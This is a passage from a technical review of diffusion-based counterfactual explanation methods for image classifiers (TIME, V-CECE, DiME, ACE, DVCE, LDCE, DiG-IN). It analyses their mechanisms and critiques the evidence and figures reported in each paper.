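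Accurate classifiers agree on almost every picture, though seldom on all of them. If two classifiers are each 99% accurate, they disagree on at most 2% of the pictures. With 10,000 pictures split evenly between two classes, at most 200 would change sets, which is about 4% of the roughly 5,000 in each set. The loss is an average over the set, so almost all of its terms would be the same for both classifiers, and the learned words should be nearly the same too.

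The problem is probably worst on the classifier's training images, which are the ones TIME uses. When a classifier fits its training data almost perfectly, as neural networks often do, sorting the images by its predictions gives nearly the same sets as sorting them by the dataset's labels. TIME's class words would then be close to the ones that Vendrow and colleagues learn without a classifier.

For example, suppose one smile classifier uses only the mouth and another uses only the creases around the eyes. Most smiling people show both signs, so the two classifiers sort portraits similarly. TIME would learn nearly the same word for "smiling" from each, and its edit would change the mouth and the eyes together. The edit would flip both classifiers' labels, and a viewer would see the same explanation for two classifiers that work differently.

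An experiment by Bender and colleagues suggests that such pairs exist in practice. They used a method that changes one learned feature of a picture at a time to examine a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. Edits to one feature, a central view down a receding track, could flip the label. They then retrained the classifier's final layer with the help of these edited pictures, and an edit that had flipped the original version's label no longer flipped the new one's. Average accuracy across the two types of car, with and without the track view, rose only from 96.4% to 97.2%. By that measure, the two versions can disagree on at most 6.4% of pictures, and may disagree on far fewer. Class words learned from how each version sorts the pictures would probably be very similar, even though the versions differ in the kind of dependence that an explanation should reveal.

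A class word can capture more about a classifier that often makes the same kind of mistake. If a fifth of the pictures the classifier labelled "hippopotamus" were rhinoceroses standing in water, the word would be more strongly associated with water than one learned from the correct labels. Pictures from a new source could help reveal such mistakes. For instance, if many people in a collection smiled only with their mouths, the two smile classifiers would sort the portraits differently, and TIME could learn from that difference.

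In TIME's defense, it confirms every flip on the classifier itself. The class word only supplies a candidate edit, much like a language model's suggestion to turn huskies into schnauzers, and a candidate can be useful wherever it comes from. If an edit changed only things the classifier ignores, the label would not flip, so a confirmed flip does show that something in the edit affected this classifier's decision on this picture. The check could also separate the two smile classifiers on any portrait where the edit happened to change the mouth but not the eyes.

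But the check can't show which part of the edit caused the flip. If an age edit smooths the skin, darkens the hair and removes the glasses, the viewer may attribute the flip to whichever change is easiest to see. The check also can't recover a feature that the learned word doesn't capture. A watermark on 1% of the pictures in a class could determine the label of every picture that has it and still have almost no effect on a word learned from the whole class.

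A high success rate doesn't show which features the classifier responds to either. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, GCD derived a direction for age from each of five portraits. The directions flipped an average of 96.4% of labels on a test set, with little variation between them, yet they altered the skin, eyes and chin in noticeably different ways. The classifier may respond to all of these features, or the five directions may share a less visible change that flips the labels.

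Methods that test altered pictures while searching for an edit can reveal more about the classifier. GCD makes many small random changes to the compressed code of one portrait and records the classifier's output for each version. It then trains a small network to predict those outputs and uses that network's gradient as the direction of the edit. Two classifiers that agree on every original portrait can still give different outputs for the altered ones, and GCD can then find different directions for them. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a similar method for text, which generates a picture from a description of a class, measures the classifier's confidence and revises the description to raise that confidence. Neither method guarantees a result that is easy to interpret, and even GCD's single direction for age was hard to sum up as one attribute.

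One could test how much TIME's words depend on the classifier by learning a second set of words from the dataset's labels, making the same edits with them, and comparing the success rates and the pictures. Jeanneret and colleagues don't report this comparison. If the results were nearly the same, the words would contain little that is specific to the classifier, and only the final check would connect the explanation to it.

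## Replacing one region by inpainting

Editing with a class word can change many parts of a photograph, as when TIME removed the red lights from a road scene and also blurred it. With inpainting, a user or a program marks one region, such as a car, and the image model redraws only that region. If the label changes, the reason should lie in or near the redrawn region. Inpainting also makes image inversion unnecessary, because the program can keep the rest of the photograph instead of regenerating it.

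*V-CECE*, by Spanos and colleagues, compares the objects in a photograph with those in a similar photograph from another class, then inpaints the differences one at a time until the predicted label changes. They conclude that convolutional networks such as DenseNet do not classify road scenes by the concepts people use, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

### How a mask restricts an edit

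A mask $m$ is an array that holds 1 wherever the model should redraw the picture and 0 everywhere else. The simplest way to use it is to overwrite the area outside the mask after each denoising step:

$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$$

Here $x^{\text{new}}_{t-1}$ is the model's latest result, $x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$ is the original photograph with this step's level of noise added, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Each step includes the real surroundings, so the model can continue a kerb or a lane marking through the gap. Models trained for inpainting also receive the mask and the visible part of the photograph as inputs, which helps them match the new region to its surroundings. *V-CECE* uses one such model, the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

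A hard edge would leave a visible seam, so programs usually blur the mask. Where $m=0.5$, the result is an equal mix of old and new. Spanos and colleagues blur the mask by 10 pixels and extend the box around each object by 35 pixels, because the extra context leads to fewer artefacts. The margin makes the edit less precise, especially for small objects. If it applies on every side, the box around a distant pedestrian grows from 20 by 50 pixels to 90 by 120, more than ten times the area.

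A mask controls where the picture changes but not what the model draws there. Traces of the old object can also remain outside the masked region, such as a car's shadow or its reflection in a wet road. Inpainting suits edits to objects best, because some concept edits, such as a change of season or weather, affect the whole picture.

### From a phrase to a mask

A concept edit is described in words, so the program has to find the part of the image they refer to. In *V-CECE*, Grounding DINO draws a box around the object, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) traces the object's outline.

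Grounding DINO encodes the image and the phrase separately and combines the two sets of features. It selects the features that best match the phrase and uses them to predict a box. According to *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024), the phrase can be an object's name or a description of its location, type, shape or colour. SAM could in principle work from the phrase directly, but *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) notes that its official code does not support the text prompts described in the original SAM paper. *Grounded SAM* (2024) presents Grounding DINO and SAM as a single tool and suggests adding Stable Diffusion for image editing.

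Detection errors can be mistaken for properties of the classifier. If the detector misses the car, the car stays in the picture and may seem irrelevant to the decision. If it mistakes a van for the car, any effect of removing the van counts as an effect of removing the car. *V-CECE* accepts detections with a confidence of 0.3 or more, a fairly low threshold that finds more real objects but also produces more false detections. Even a correct detection can be ambiguous, because a road scene may contain several cars and only one may be in the way.

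Other methods, including *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), use the classifier's gradients to choose the region. Starting from a phrase also works with black-box classifiers, whose gradients are unavailable, and the phrase already names the region.

### Adding and removing objects

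Replacing an object is the simplest case, because the old object marks the place for the new one. An added object has no existing outline to use, so *V-CECE* asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet which object in the picture it should appear in front of. The answer might be "wall" for a painting or "bed" for a pillow. The prompt rules out positions such as "above" and "next to", because Grounding DINO needs the name of an object it can find. *V-CECE* then places the new object somewhere within the area that the existing one covers.

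Spanos and colleagues set the inpainting model to redraw the masked area completely. Adding a pillow may therefore also give the bed a new blanket, and adding a pedestrian in front of a building may change the building. If the label flips, the new object may not be the cause.

To remove an object, an inpainting model has to draw whatever was behind it, which the photograph doesn't show. *V-CECE* asks Claude what that is likely to be, again as a single word such as "wall", "floor" or "background", and uses the answer to guide the inpainting. "Remove the car" becomes something like "replace the car with road". That is a reasonable reading, but the inpainting model has to invent the road and any markings, kerbs or distant vehicles on it.

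The model has to generate more of the image when the object being removed is larger. Spanos and colleagues found that removing large objects easily leaves artefacts, and that BDD100K often shows large cars close to the camera. These cars are also the most likely to give the driver a reason to stop. In one of their examples, the classifier and the human judges agreed that removing the car ahead changed the scene to "Move", but a visible flaw remained where the car had been.

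### Taking the edits from a nearby image

*V-CECE* gets its list of edits by comparing images, a method taken from *Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023). The method needs a collection of images with annotated contents. It looks at the images that the classifier puts in the target class and finds the one closest in meaning to the image being explained. The explanation is the list of edits that would turn the original image's annotations into those of the image it found. For example, if the classifier calls an animal in a forest "wild" and an animal in a bedroom "domestic", the explanation is to replace the forest with a bedroom.

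To define "closest", Dervakos and colleagues use a hierarchy of concepts. For their images they take it from WordNet, a database of English words that places each concept under more general ones. Replacing one concept with another costs the number of links on the shortest path between them. Suppose that cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are both animals. Then:

- Replacing a cat with a dog costs 2, because the path runs from cat to mammal to dog.
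- Replacing a cat with an ant costs 4, because the path has to go up to animal and down through insect.
- Adding or deleting a concept costs its distance from the top of the hierarchy, which is 1 for "animal" and 3 for "cat" if "animal" is just below the top.

Users can also rule out an edit by giving it an infinite cost. Dervakos and colleagues suggest this for changing an old person into a young one, which is impossible in reality.

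This method produced some useful hypotheses about a classifier of places. The smallest change from "bedroom" to "playhouse" was adding a child, and from "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office" it was adding a cat. In both cases the second image was really a bedroom that the classifier had mislabelled. But the two photographs in each pair also differed in ways that weren't annotated, and any of those could have caused the mistake. Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't know whether editing an image would flip its label, since they had no way to edit the pixels. They named generative models as the next step, and *V-CECE* uses them.

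### Finding the cheapest set of edits

Let $A$ be the set of concepts in the original image and $B$ the set in the nearby image from the target class. A matching $M$ pairs some members of $A$ with members of $B$. Each pair is a substitution, every unpaired member of $A$ is a deletion, and every unpaired member of $B$ is an insertion. The method looks for the matching with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_M\;\sum_{(a,b)\in M}c(a\to b)\;+\sum_{a\ \text{unpaired}}c(\text{delete }a)\;+\sum_{b\ \text{unpaired}}c(\text{insert }b)$$

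This is a standard assignment problem, called bipartite matching, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly without trying every combination.

For a small example with invented costs, suppose that the original scene contains a car and a streetlight and the nearby one contains only a tree. Deleting the car costs 6, deleting the streetlight costs 7 and inserting the tree costs 6. Turning the car into a tree costs 9, and turning the streetlight into a tree costs 8. There are three possibilities:

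| Plan | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Delete the car, delete the streetlight, insert the tree | 6 + 7 + 6 = 19 |
| Turn the car into a tree, delete the streetlight | 9 + 7 = 16 |
| Turn the streetlight into a tree, delete the car | 8 + 6 = 14 |

The last plan has the lowest total, and it happens to make sense on a street. But if turning the streetlight into a tree had added 11 to the total, that plan would have come to 17, and the plan with the lowest total would have put a tree where the car stood, in the middle of the road.

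Plans like this can easily arise. The shortest path between two concepts is never longer than the path through the top of the hierarchy, so substituting one for the other never costs more than deleting one and inserting the other. The matching can therefore pair unrelated objects. The costs also depend on how finely WordNet divides each subject, since a concept further down the hierarchy costs more to add or delete. Dervakos and colleagues accept that path length isn't necessarily the best measure of similarity.

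Sets of concepts also leave out how the objects relate to each other. In an example from Dervakos and colleagues, a picture of a cyclist and a picture of a pedestrian standing by a parked bicycle both contain a person and a bicycle. They could add relations such as "riding" to their descriptions, and Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, compare whole graphs of objects and relations. *V-CECE* uses sets. According to Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *U-CECE*, sets are fast to compare but miss relations, while finding the exact distance between graphs quickly becomes impractical as the graphs grow.

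### Choosing the order and stopping at the flip

The matching returns an unordered set of edits, but their order matters because *V-CECE* stops as soon as the label changes. Spanos and colleagues tested three ways to choose the order.

In **local ordering**, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the current picture and the remaining edits at each step and picks the most sensible edit to make next. Seeing the updated picture helps it avoid contradictions, such as putting a blanket on a couch that is due for removal. The prompt lists the objects to add and the objects to remove separately, so Claude can also pair them differently from the matching.

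**Global ordering** in *V-CECE* ranks the edits by a score adapted from Dervakos and colleagues and starts with the highest. In the original version, a concept's importance is the number of times the explanations for a whole class add it, minus the number of times they remove it, divided by the number of explanations. If 100 explanations add "car" 5 times and remove it 45 times, its importance is −0.40.

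**Local-global ordering** keeps to the edits proposed for the particular image but takes them in order of their importance for the class.

Spanos and colleagues calculate the global score from the proposed edits, before the classifier has labelled any edited picture, although they describe it as showing which edits most often flip the label. The score therefore depends on the classifier only through how it sorted the original photographs. TIME's class words depend on the classifier in the same way.

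Each edit starts from the previous edit's output, so the edits and any damage to the image accumulate until the label changes or the list runs out.

The final picture can therefore contain edits that had no effect on the classifier's label. In one of Spanos and colleagues' examples, the inpainting model removed a white car, which was enough for the human judges to choose "Move". The classifier changed its label only after the next edit replaced a tree with a streetlight. They call this second edit extraneous to the driving decision and blame the classifier's limited understanding. But the classifier may have needed both changes, or the streetlight alone may have been enough. Making only the second edit to the original photograph would help to distinguish these cases and would take only one more round of inpainting, but *V-CECE* doesn't do this.

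### What the guarantee covers

Spanos and colleagues claim that the matching gives the smallest set of edits and that applying all of them guarantees a flip. The set is smallest only in terms of WordNet costs. The matching minimises the cost of making one description equal to another, which may not be the same as minimising the cost of changing the classifier's label. In the example with the car and the streetlight, the best plan costs 14, but deleting the car costs only 6 and might flip the label by itself. Spanos and colleagues recognise that a smaller subset may be enough, so they stop at the first flip. The most effective edit may also be missing from the list. If the nearby image has no green traffic light, *V-CECE* will never try adding one.

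The guarantee of a flip comes from the earlier method by Dervakos and colleagues, where it made sense because the edits lead to a real photograph that the classifier has already put in the target class. In *V-CECE* the edits lead to an inpainted picture whose list of objects matches that photograph's, but whose pixels may look nothing like it, so a flip isn't guaranteed. On road scenes, between 11.1% and 15.2% of DenseNet's labels never flipped, depending on the ordering.

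These failures show that the annotated objects were not enough to determine DenseNet's label. Either the label depended on something the annotations left out, or the inpainted objects didn't affect DenseNet as real ones would. A method that only compares descriptions would miss such cases.

Editing the pictures also shows how many of the proposed changes are unnecessary. On indoor scenes from Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs, the method of Dervakos and colleagues proposed about 12 to 13 edits per image, but *V-CECE* flipped the label after two or three.

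### Results on road scenes

The table gives the results for BDD100K, with ranges covering the three orderings. The last three columns come from a survey of 31 people on a subset of the pictures. Respondents saw each original photograph and its sequence of edits, then chose the step at which the label should change from "Stop" to "Move". They also judged whether the picture was free of severe artefacts. The Claude models date from 2024 and early 2025, and "thinking" means the model reasoned in text before answering.

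| Classifier | Success rate (%) | Mean edits | Mean edits in survey | Edits needed according to people | Looked correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.8–88.9 | 4.8–5.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 59.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 81.4–95.4 | 4.9–5.9 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 34.2 |
| EfficientNet | 87.8–98.1 | 3.8–4.1 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30.2 |
| Swin | 82.6–94.1 | 4.7–5.4 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 56.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.1–95.6 | 3.1–3.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 69.6 |
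| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6–98.1 | 2.4–3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.5–99.8 | 3.0–3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 96.4–98.2 | 3.8–4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 70.0 |

DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbouring patches of an image. Swin is a transformer, which relates patches to one another through attention. All four usually needed more edits than the Claude models.

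In their discussion, Spanos and colleagues give 59.7% as the share of DenseNet's pictures that looked wrong, but their table and appendix give it as the share that looked right. Their appendix also gives 78.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 81.2%. ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and Swin needed more edits in the survey than in the main test, so the surveyed pictures were probably not typical of those classifiers.

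The FID values 90.42 and 81.90 and the S³ value 0.6169 appear both for DenseNet on road scenes and for ResNet18 on Visual Genome. Two different Claude models also have the same FID, 78.94, in the Visual Genome results, so the copying error may well be in those results, but DenseNet's FID of 81.9 is still uncertain. The comparison it supported doesn't depend on it, because under global ordering the FID is 99.4 for DenseNet and 45.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither value appears twice.

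Inpainting one region at a time also preserved scenes less well than TIME did when the classifier was DenseNet. Its S³ was 0.63 with local ordering and 0.55 with global ordering, compared with 0.77 for TIME. A mask limits each edit, but five edits together may replace much of the picture.

### Do convolutional networks lack human concepts?

Spanos and colleagues argue that convolutional networks and vision transformers depend on statistical cues such as colour and texture, whereas vision-language models recognise the same changes in meaning as people do. Their main evidence is the number of edits needed to change a classifier's decision. If the car is the reason to stop, removing it should be enough, and a classifier that still returns "Stop" must be responding to something else. They also cite the poor quality of DenseNet's final pictures.

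The picture quality adds little to this argument, because artefacts accumulate with each edit. If every edit has a 9% chance of visibly spoiling the picture, whatever the classifier, about 81% of pictures should still look correct after 2.19 edits (Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average in the survey) and about 61% after 5.22 (DenseNet's average). The survey found 81.2% and 59.7%. The calculation is rough because it treats every sequence as having the average length, but it reproduces nearly the whole difference without assuming that the two classifiers use different concepts. It doesn't work for ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, whose pictures looked much worse than it would predict from their average numbers of edits.

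For both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DenseNet, the ordering that needed the fewest edits also gave the best pictures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this was local-global ordering, with 87.9% of pictures looking correct. Local ordering needed the most edits and had the lowest share of correct-looking pictures, at 74.0%. For DenseNet, local ordering needed the fewest edits and gave the best pictures.

DenseNet may have needed more edits because it doesn't use the concept of "a car in the way". The inpainting model may also have left something car-like behind, such as a shadow or a dark smear on the road, that DenseNet responded to and that people and Claude overlooked. This would be a weakness in DenseNet too, but a different one from lacking the concept. Spanos and colleagues found that the conventional networks mostly became less confident in their labels as the edits accumulated, and that the Claude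 models did so less. They attribute this to artefacts, which suggests that the conventional networks are more sensitive to image damage.

The survey also exaggerates how early people would change the label. Each sequence ends when the classifier's label flips, so people couldn't choose a later edit. If Claude's label flipped after one edit, they could choose only that edit or "none of the above". The average for people is therefore almost certain to be lower than the average for the classifier. The gap is much larger for DenseNet (three edits) than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (less than one), but longer sequences also allow a larger gap.

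Claude 3.5 Sonnet both helps to plan the edits and is one of the classifiers, so it might choose the changes most likely to flip its own label. The results don't support this for the order of the edits. Claude's label flipped after 3.1 edits with local ordering, which Claude chooses, and after 2.7 with global ordering, which it doesn't. DenseNet, in contrast, needed fewer edits when Claude chose the order. But in all three versions Claude also decides where to place new objects and what to put behind removed ones, and nobody has tested how much that affects the results.

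Spanos and colleagues also told the Claude classifiers that the label depends on whether the car has to stop or move given its surroundings, and asked them to "Pay attention to the semantics that define each class". DenseNet had to learn the classes from labelled examples, without a definition in words. This difference could account for some of the apparent agreement between Claude and people.

Even on road scenes, the vision-language models and the convolutional networks overlap in how many edits they needed. EfficientNet needed 3.8 to 4.1, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. With thinking off, Claude needed 3.0 to 3.5, although its weights were the same. If the number of edits measured whether a model has human concepts, it shouldn't depend on whether the model reasons aloud first. Spanos and colleagues also note that the most important concept scored higher for the vision-language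 models than for the convolutional networks, which would mean a few concepts consistently mattered. That is true of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude 3 Haiku's highest score was 0.23, the same as DenseNet's, and it had 39 concepts with a non-zero score, while DenseNet had 35.

The strongest evidence against the general conclusion comes from the indoor scenes:

| Classifier on Visual Genome | Success rate (%) | Mean edits |
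|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 96.4–98.4 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96.6–99.8 | 2.1–2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4–98.9 | 2.7–3.0 |

ResNet18, a convolutional network, needed slightly fewer edits than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between the two tasks is a more likely explanation than the reasoning applied to DenseNet, which would imply that ResNet18 has human concepts. A list of objects suits the room task well because a bed or a refrigerator is strong evidence of the type of room, wherever it stands. It suits road scenes less well because position matters too.

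Changing a classifier's label with only a few edits doesn't prove that it uses human concepts. Replacing a bed repaints a large part of a bedroom image, and a fragile classifier's label might flip because of damage from the repainting rather than the bed's absence. A placebo edit of the same size, such as repainting a stretch of wall, would help show how often that happens.

The results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that, on road scenes edited with this inpainting model, removing the objects that matter to people flips DenseNet's label less readily than Claude's. To test whether DenseNet responds to a car in the way, one could take only the pictures in which the first edit removed that car and left no visible flaw, and count how many labels flipped after that edit. A better test would compare frames from before and after the car ahead moves off, which is possible because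 BDD100K's pictures come from driving videos. The frames would differ in other ways too, but none of the differences would come from an image generator.

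## Steering the edit with the classifier's gradients

If two smile classifiers give the original portraits the same labels, TIME would propose much the same edit for both, even if one uses the mouth and the other uses the eyes. Gradients can distinguish the two classifiers. For each pixel value, the gradient measures how fast the classifier's score for the target class would rise as that value increased. The first classifier's gradient should be strongest around the mouth and the second's around the eyes.

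Methods that follow the classifier's gradient don't need a list of concepts or a learned word, and several use no text at all. But following the gradient also leads to adversarial examples, so each method needs a filter to suppress changes that people can't see. These filters make the edits easier to understand, though they can also remove real evidence of what the classifier responds to.

### The guidance formula and its two difficulties

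By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes a noisy picture $x_t$ more like a typical picture of class $y$ has two parts:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The first part makes the picture more realistic, and the diffusion model supplies it. The second makes the class more likely, and the classifier can supply that. At each step the diffusion model proposes an average value $\mu_\theta$ and a variance $\Sigma_\theta$ for the next, less noisy picture. Guidance shifts the average:

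$$\tilde\mu_t=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(y\mid x_t)$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives to the target class, and $s$ sets the strength. Suppose that at one pixel the proposed value is 0.40, the variance is 0.01 and the gradient is 5. With $s=1$, the new value is 0.45. Counterfactual methods usually also subtract the gradient of the distance from the original photograph, to keep the edited picture close to it.

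The formula requires a classifier that works on noisy images. Classifier guidance originally used classifiers trained on such images, but the classifier being explained was usually trained only on clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy image may carry little useful information.

Denoising the picture first doesn't stop an ordinary classifier's gradient from favouring adversarial patterns. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* tested guidance with a Swin transformer on denoised pictures. In one example, the classifier's confidence that a ladybird was a weevil reached 99% with hardly any visible change.

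### DiME and ACE

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) deals with the noise most thoroughly. Its method, DiME, adds noise to the photograph and then removes it in guided steps. Before each step, DiME runs the ordinary denoising process all the way to a clean picture and computes the classifier's gradient on that picture.

DiME approximates the gradient for the noisy picture, because calculating exactly how the clean picture depends on the noisy one would take too much memory. The formula for adding noise multiplies the clean picture $x$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so DiME divides the gradient for the clean picture by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This shortcut avoids sending gradients back through the whole process, although Schrodi and colleagues describe DiME as doing so. The repeated denoising is still slow. DiME starts 60 steps from the end, so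 one attempt takes about 1,800 denoising steps, and it makes up to three attempts, giving the classifier more weight each time.

ACE turns the procedure round. It runs an adversarial attack on the photograph but places a diffusion model in front of the classifier as a filter:

$$\min_{x'}\;L\big(f(F_\tau(x')),y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x)$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to $x'$ and then removes it, and $L$ is the classifier's loss for the target class $y'$. Denoising tends to erase the fine patterns that attacks normally exploit, so the attack has to make changes that survive it. Jeanneret and colleagues ran 50 rounds of attack through a filter of only five denoising steps, because the gradient takes more computation with every extra step. Neither DiME nor ACE uses text, and both need a diffusion model that can generate the right kind of picture.

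### Borrowing the gradient of a robust classifier

DVCE, the method in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, avoids the repeated denoising. It estimates the clean picture from a single guess of the noise:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

To limit adversarial patterns, DVCE uses a second classifier, trained to resist them, whose gradients tend to produce visible changes. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier being explained and $w$ that of the robust one. DVCE projects $w$ onto the cone of directions within 30° of $v$, which gives the direction in the cone closest to $w$. Because this direction is within 30° of $v$, a small enough step along it should always raise the original classifier's score.

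This sounds like a modest correction, but Schrodi and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in about 98% of cases. Two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If $v$ and $w$ are exactly perpendicular and of length 1, the projected direction is

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,v+\sin 30^\circ\,w\approx0.87\,v+0.5\,w$$

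The explained classifier contributes most of this direction. Yet Schrodi and colleagues found that DVCE's pictures looked much the same when only the robust classifier guided the edit, probably because most of $v$ is invisible noise. That noise can flip the label while $w$ produces the features a viewer notices. The visible changes then explain the robust classifier instead of the intended one.

DVCE's pictures for three ordinary ImageNet classifiers differ in their details, so the explained classifier has some influence. But the user study in the DVCE paper can't show how much of the visible change comes from that classifier, because the study used a robust classifier on its own, without the projection.

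### Keeping the parts that match the generator's class direction

Schrodi and colleagues designed LDCE to filter the classifier's gradient without a second classifier. It decides which parts of the gradient to keep by using the difference between the generator's noise predictions with and without a caption, which classifier-free guidance already relies on.

The method encodes the photograph, adds noise to the code and repeats these steps until the code is clean:

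1. The diffusion model guesses the noise twice, once with an empty caption, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and once with a caption for the target class, $\epsilon_c$, such as "a photo of a rose".
2. LDCE estimates the clean code from $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and decodes it into a picture for the classifier.
3. It calculates two gradients with respect to the noisy code, one for the classifier's loss and one for the distance from the original photograph.
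4. At each position in the code, it measures the angle between the classifier's gradient and $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing$. If the angle is above a threshold of 45° to 55°, depending on the dataset, it sets the gradient there to zero.
5. It scales both gradients to a fixed length, adds them to $\epsilon_\varnothing$ with separate weights, and takes one denoising step.

For example, suppose the classifier's gradient at some position is $(2,0)$. If the class direction there is $(3,2)$, the angle between them is about 34° and the gradient is kept. If the class direction is $(1,3)$, the angle is about 72° and the gradient is set to zero. The caption affects the picture only by determining which of the classifier's gradients are kept.

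Some adversarial noise should pass the filter by chance, because Stable Diffusion's code has four numbers at each position, and two random directions in four dimensions lie within 50° of each other about 12% of the time. Step 5 then scales the surviving gradient back to full length. The filter can also discard the gradient for a feature that really influences the classifier, if the generator doesn't associate that feature with the class name.

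Schrodi and colleagues tested LDCE on four kinds of classifier: a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 for faces, OpenCLIP for pets, and DINO, a network trained without labels, with an added linear classifier for flowers. These are the results for the ResNet-50, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Success rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 84.0 | 23.9 |
| LDCE, no filter | 98.4 | 21.7 |
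| LDCE, filtered by a class-conditional generator | 83.1 | 14.0 |
| LDCE, filtered by a text-to-image model | 84.4 | 21.0 |

With the class-conditional generator, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, the filter improved FID by about a third but lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. With the text version, the success rate fell by a similar amount but FID barely improved, possibly because that generator wasn't trained on ImageNet. On the same graphics card, LDCE's text version took 39 seconds per picture, while the earlier methods DVCE and ACE took about 53 and 184 seconds.

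The most convincing evidence for LDCE comes from unedited photographs. Schrodi and colleagues took pictures that the ResNet-50 had misclassified and generated counterfactuals towards the correct class. For a young bald eagle, the edit added the white head of an adult. For a painted wooden spoon labelled "maraca", it also changed the features that seemed to mislead the classifier. They first tried to confirm these faults with InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, but it often failed to make the requested edits. They then collected 50 photographs of each kind from the internet, and the classifier misclassified 88% of the young eagles and 74% of the painted spoons. A matching set of adult eagles and plain spoons would have completed the comparison, but error rates this high leave little doubt that the classifier has trouble with such objects.

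A single LDCE picture is less reliable because the features that the method adds or removes depend on the random starting noise. Schrodi and colleagues therefore recommend making several versions. The method also sometimes distorts people and secondary objects, particularly in crowded scenes.

### Optimising through the whole sampling process

Guidance adjusts a picture one step at a time, using a rough estimate of how it will turn out. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, instead judge only the finished picture. With the DDIM sampler, the result depends entirely on the starting code $z_T$, the encoded caption $C_t$ at each step and the empty-caption vector $\varnothing_t$ at each step. The method adjusts all three to maximise

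$$\log p_f(y\mid x)-d(x,\hat x)$$

where $x$ is the finished picture and $\hat x$ the original photograph. The gradient runs from the classifier back through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recalculates them as needed.

To edit a photograph, DiG-IN goes through the following stages:

1. A captioning model, OpenFlamingo, describes the background, and the program combines this with the original class name, as in "an image of a koala hanging on a tree".
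2. Null-text inversion finds a starting code and empty-caption vectors that reproduce the photograph.
3. The program replaces the old class name with the target's and copies the attention maps, much as prompt-to-prompt does. This gives a first version of the edit without using the classifier.
4. The attention maps for the old class name locate the object, and a segmentation model outlines it. The distance $d$ then counts only changes outside the outline.
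5. An optimiser makes 20 adjustments, running the full denoising process for each one.

Averaging the classifier's loss over 16 randomly cropped, slightly noisy copies of the picture discourages changes that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels.

In stage 3, the edit reflects what the generator has learned about the target class before the classifier has any influence. In one example, replacing "Walker hound" with "redbone", another breed of dog, produced a picture for which the classifier's confidence in "redbone" was 0.00. After the optimisation, its confidence was 0.99. Comparing these two pictures reveals more about the classifier than comparing the final picture with the original photograph, so it would be useful to show all three.

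Augustin and colleagues used the same settings to apply the method to several vision transformers and convolutional networks, trained to recognise ImageNet objects, birds, cars or food, and to a CLIP model that classified attributes of faces. Edits of the same photograph differed visibly between ImageNet classifiers, which is some evidence that the classifier shapes the result.

In a user study with 30 participants and 30 photographs, people preferred DiG-IN's picture to DVCE's in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE's in 18.1%. They found 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, against 40.4% of DVCE's. The study excluded photographs for which either method reached a confidence below 0.8, so it doesn't measure how often the methods succeed. It also measured whether the edit showed convincing features of the target class, but Stable Diffusion can draw these from the class name alone.

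The same optimisation can find faults that nobody has thought to look for. Augustin and colleagues started from a generated picture of a steel arch bridge and maximised the difference between CLIP's confidence in that class and that of a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The result was a stone bridge that CLIP still labelled "steel arch bridge". CLIP made the same error on real photographs of stone bridges, and it mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's validation pictures of viaducts as steel arch bridges. When DiG-IN edited some of those pictures until CLIP labelled them "viaduct", the shape of the arch changed, which suggests that CLIP relies on shape more than on material.

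DiG-IN can only produce images of things its generator can draw. For example, Stable Diffusion drew a person when given the prompt "Clumber", a spaniel breed, and the optimisation couldn't turn the person into a dog.

### Limiting where the picture may change

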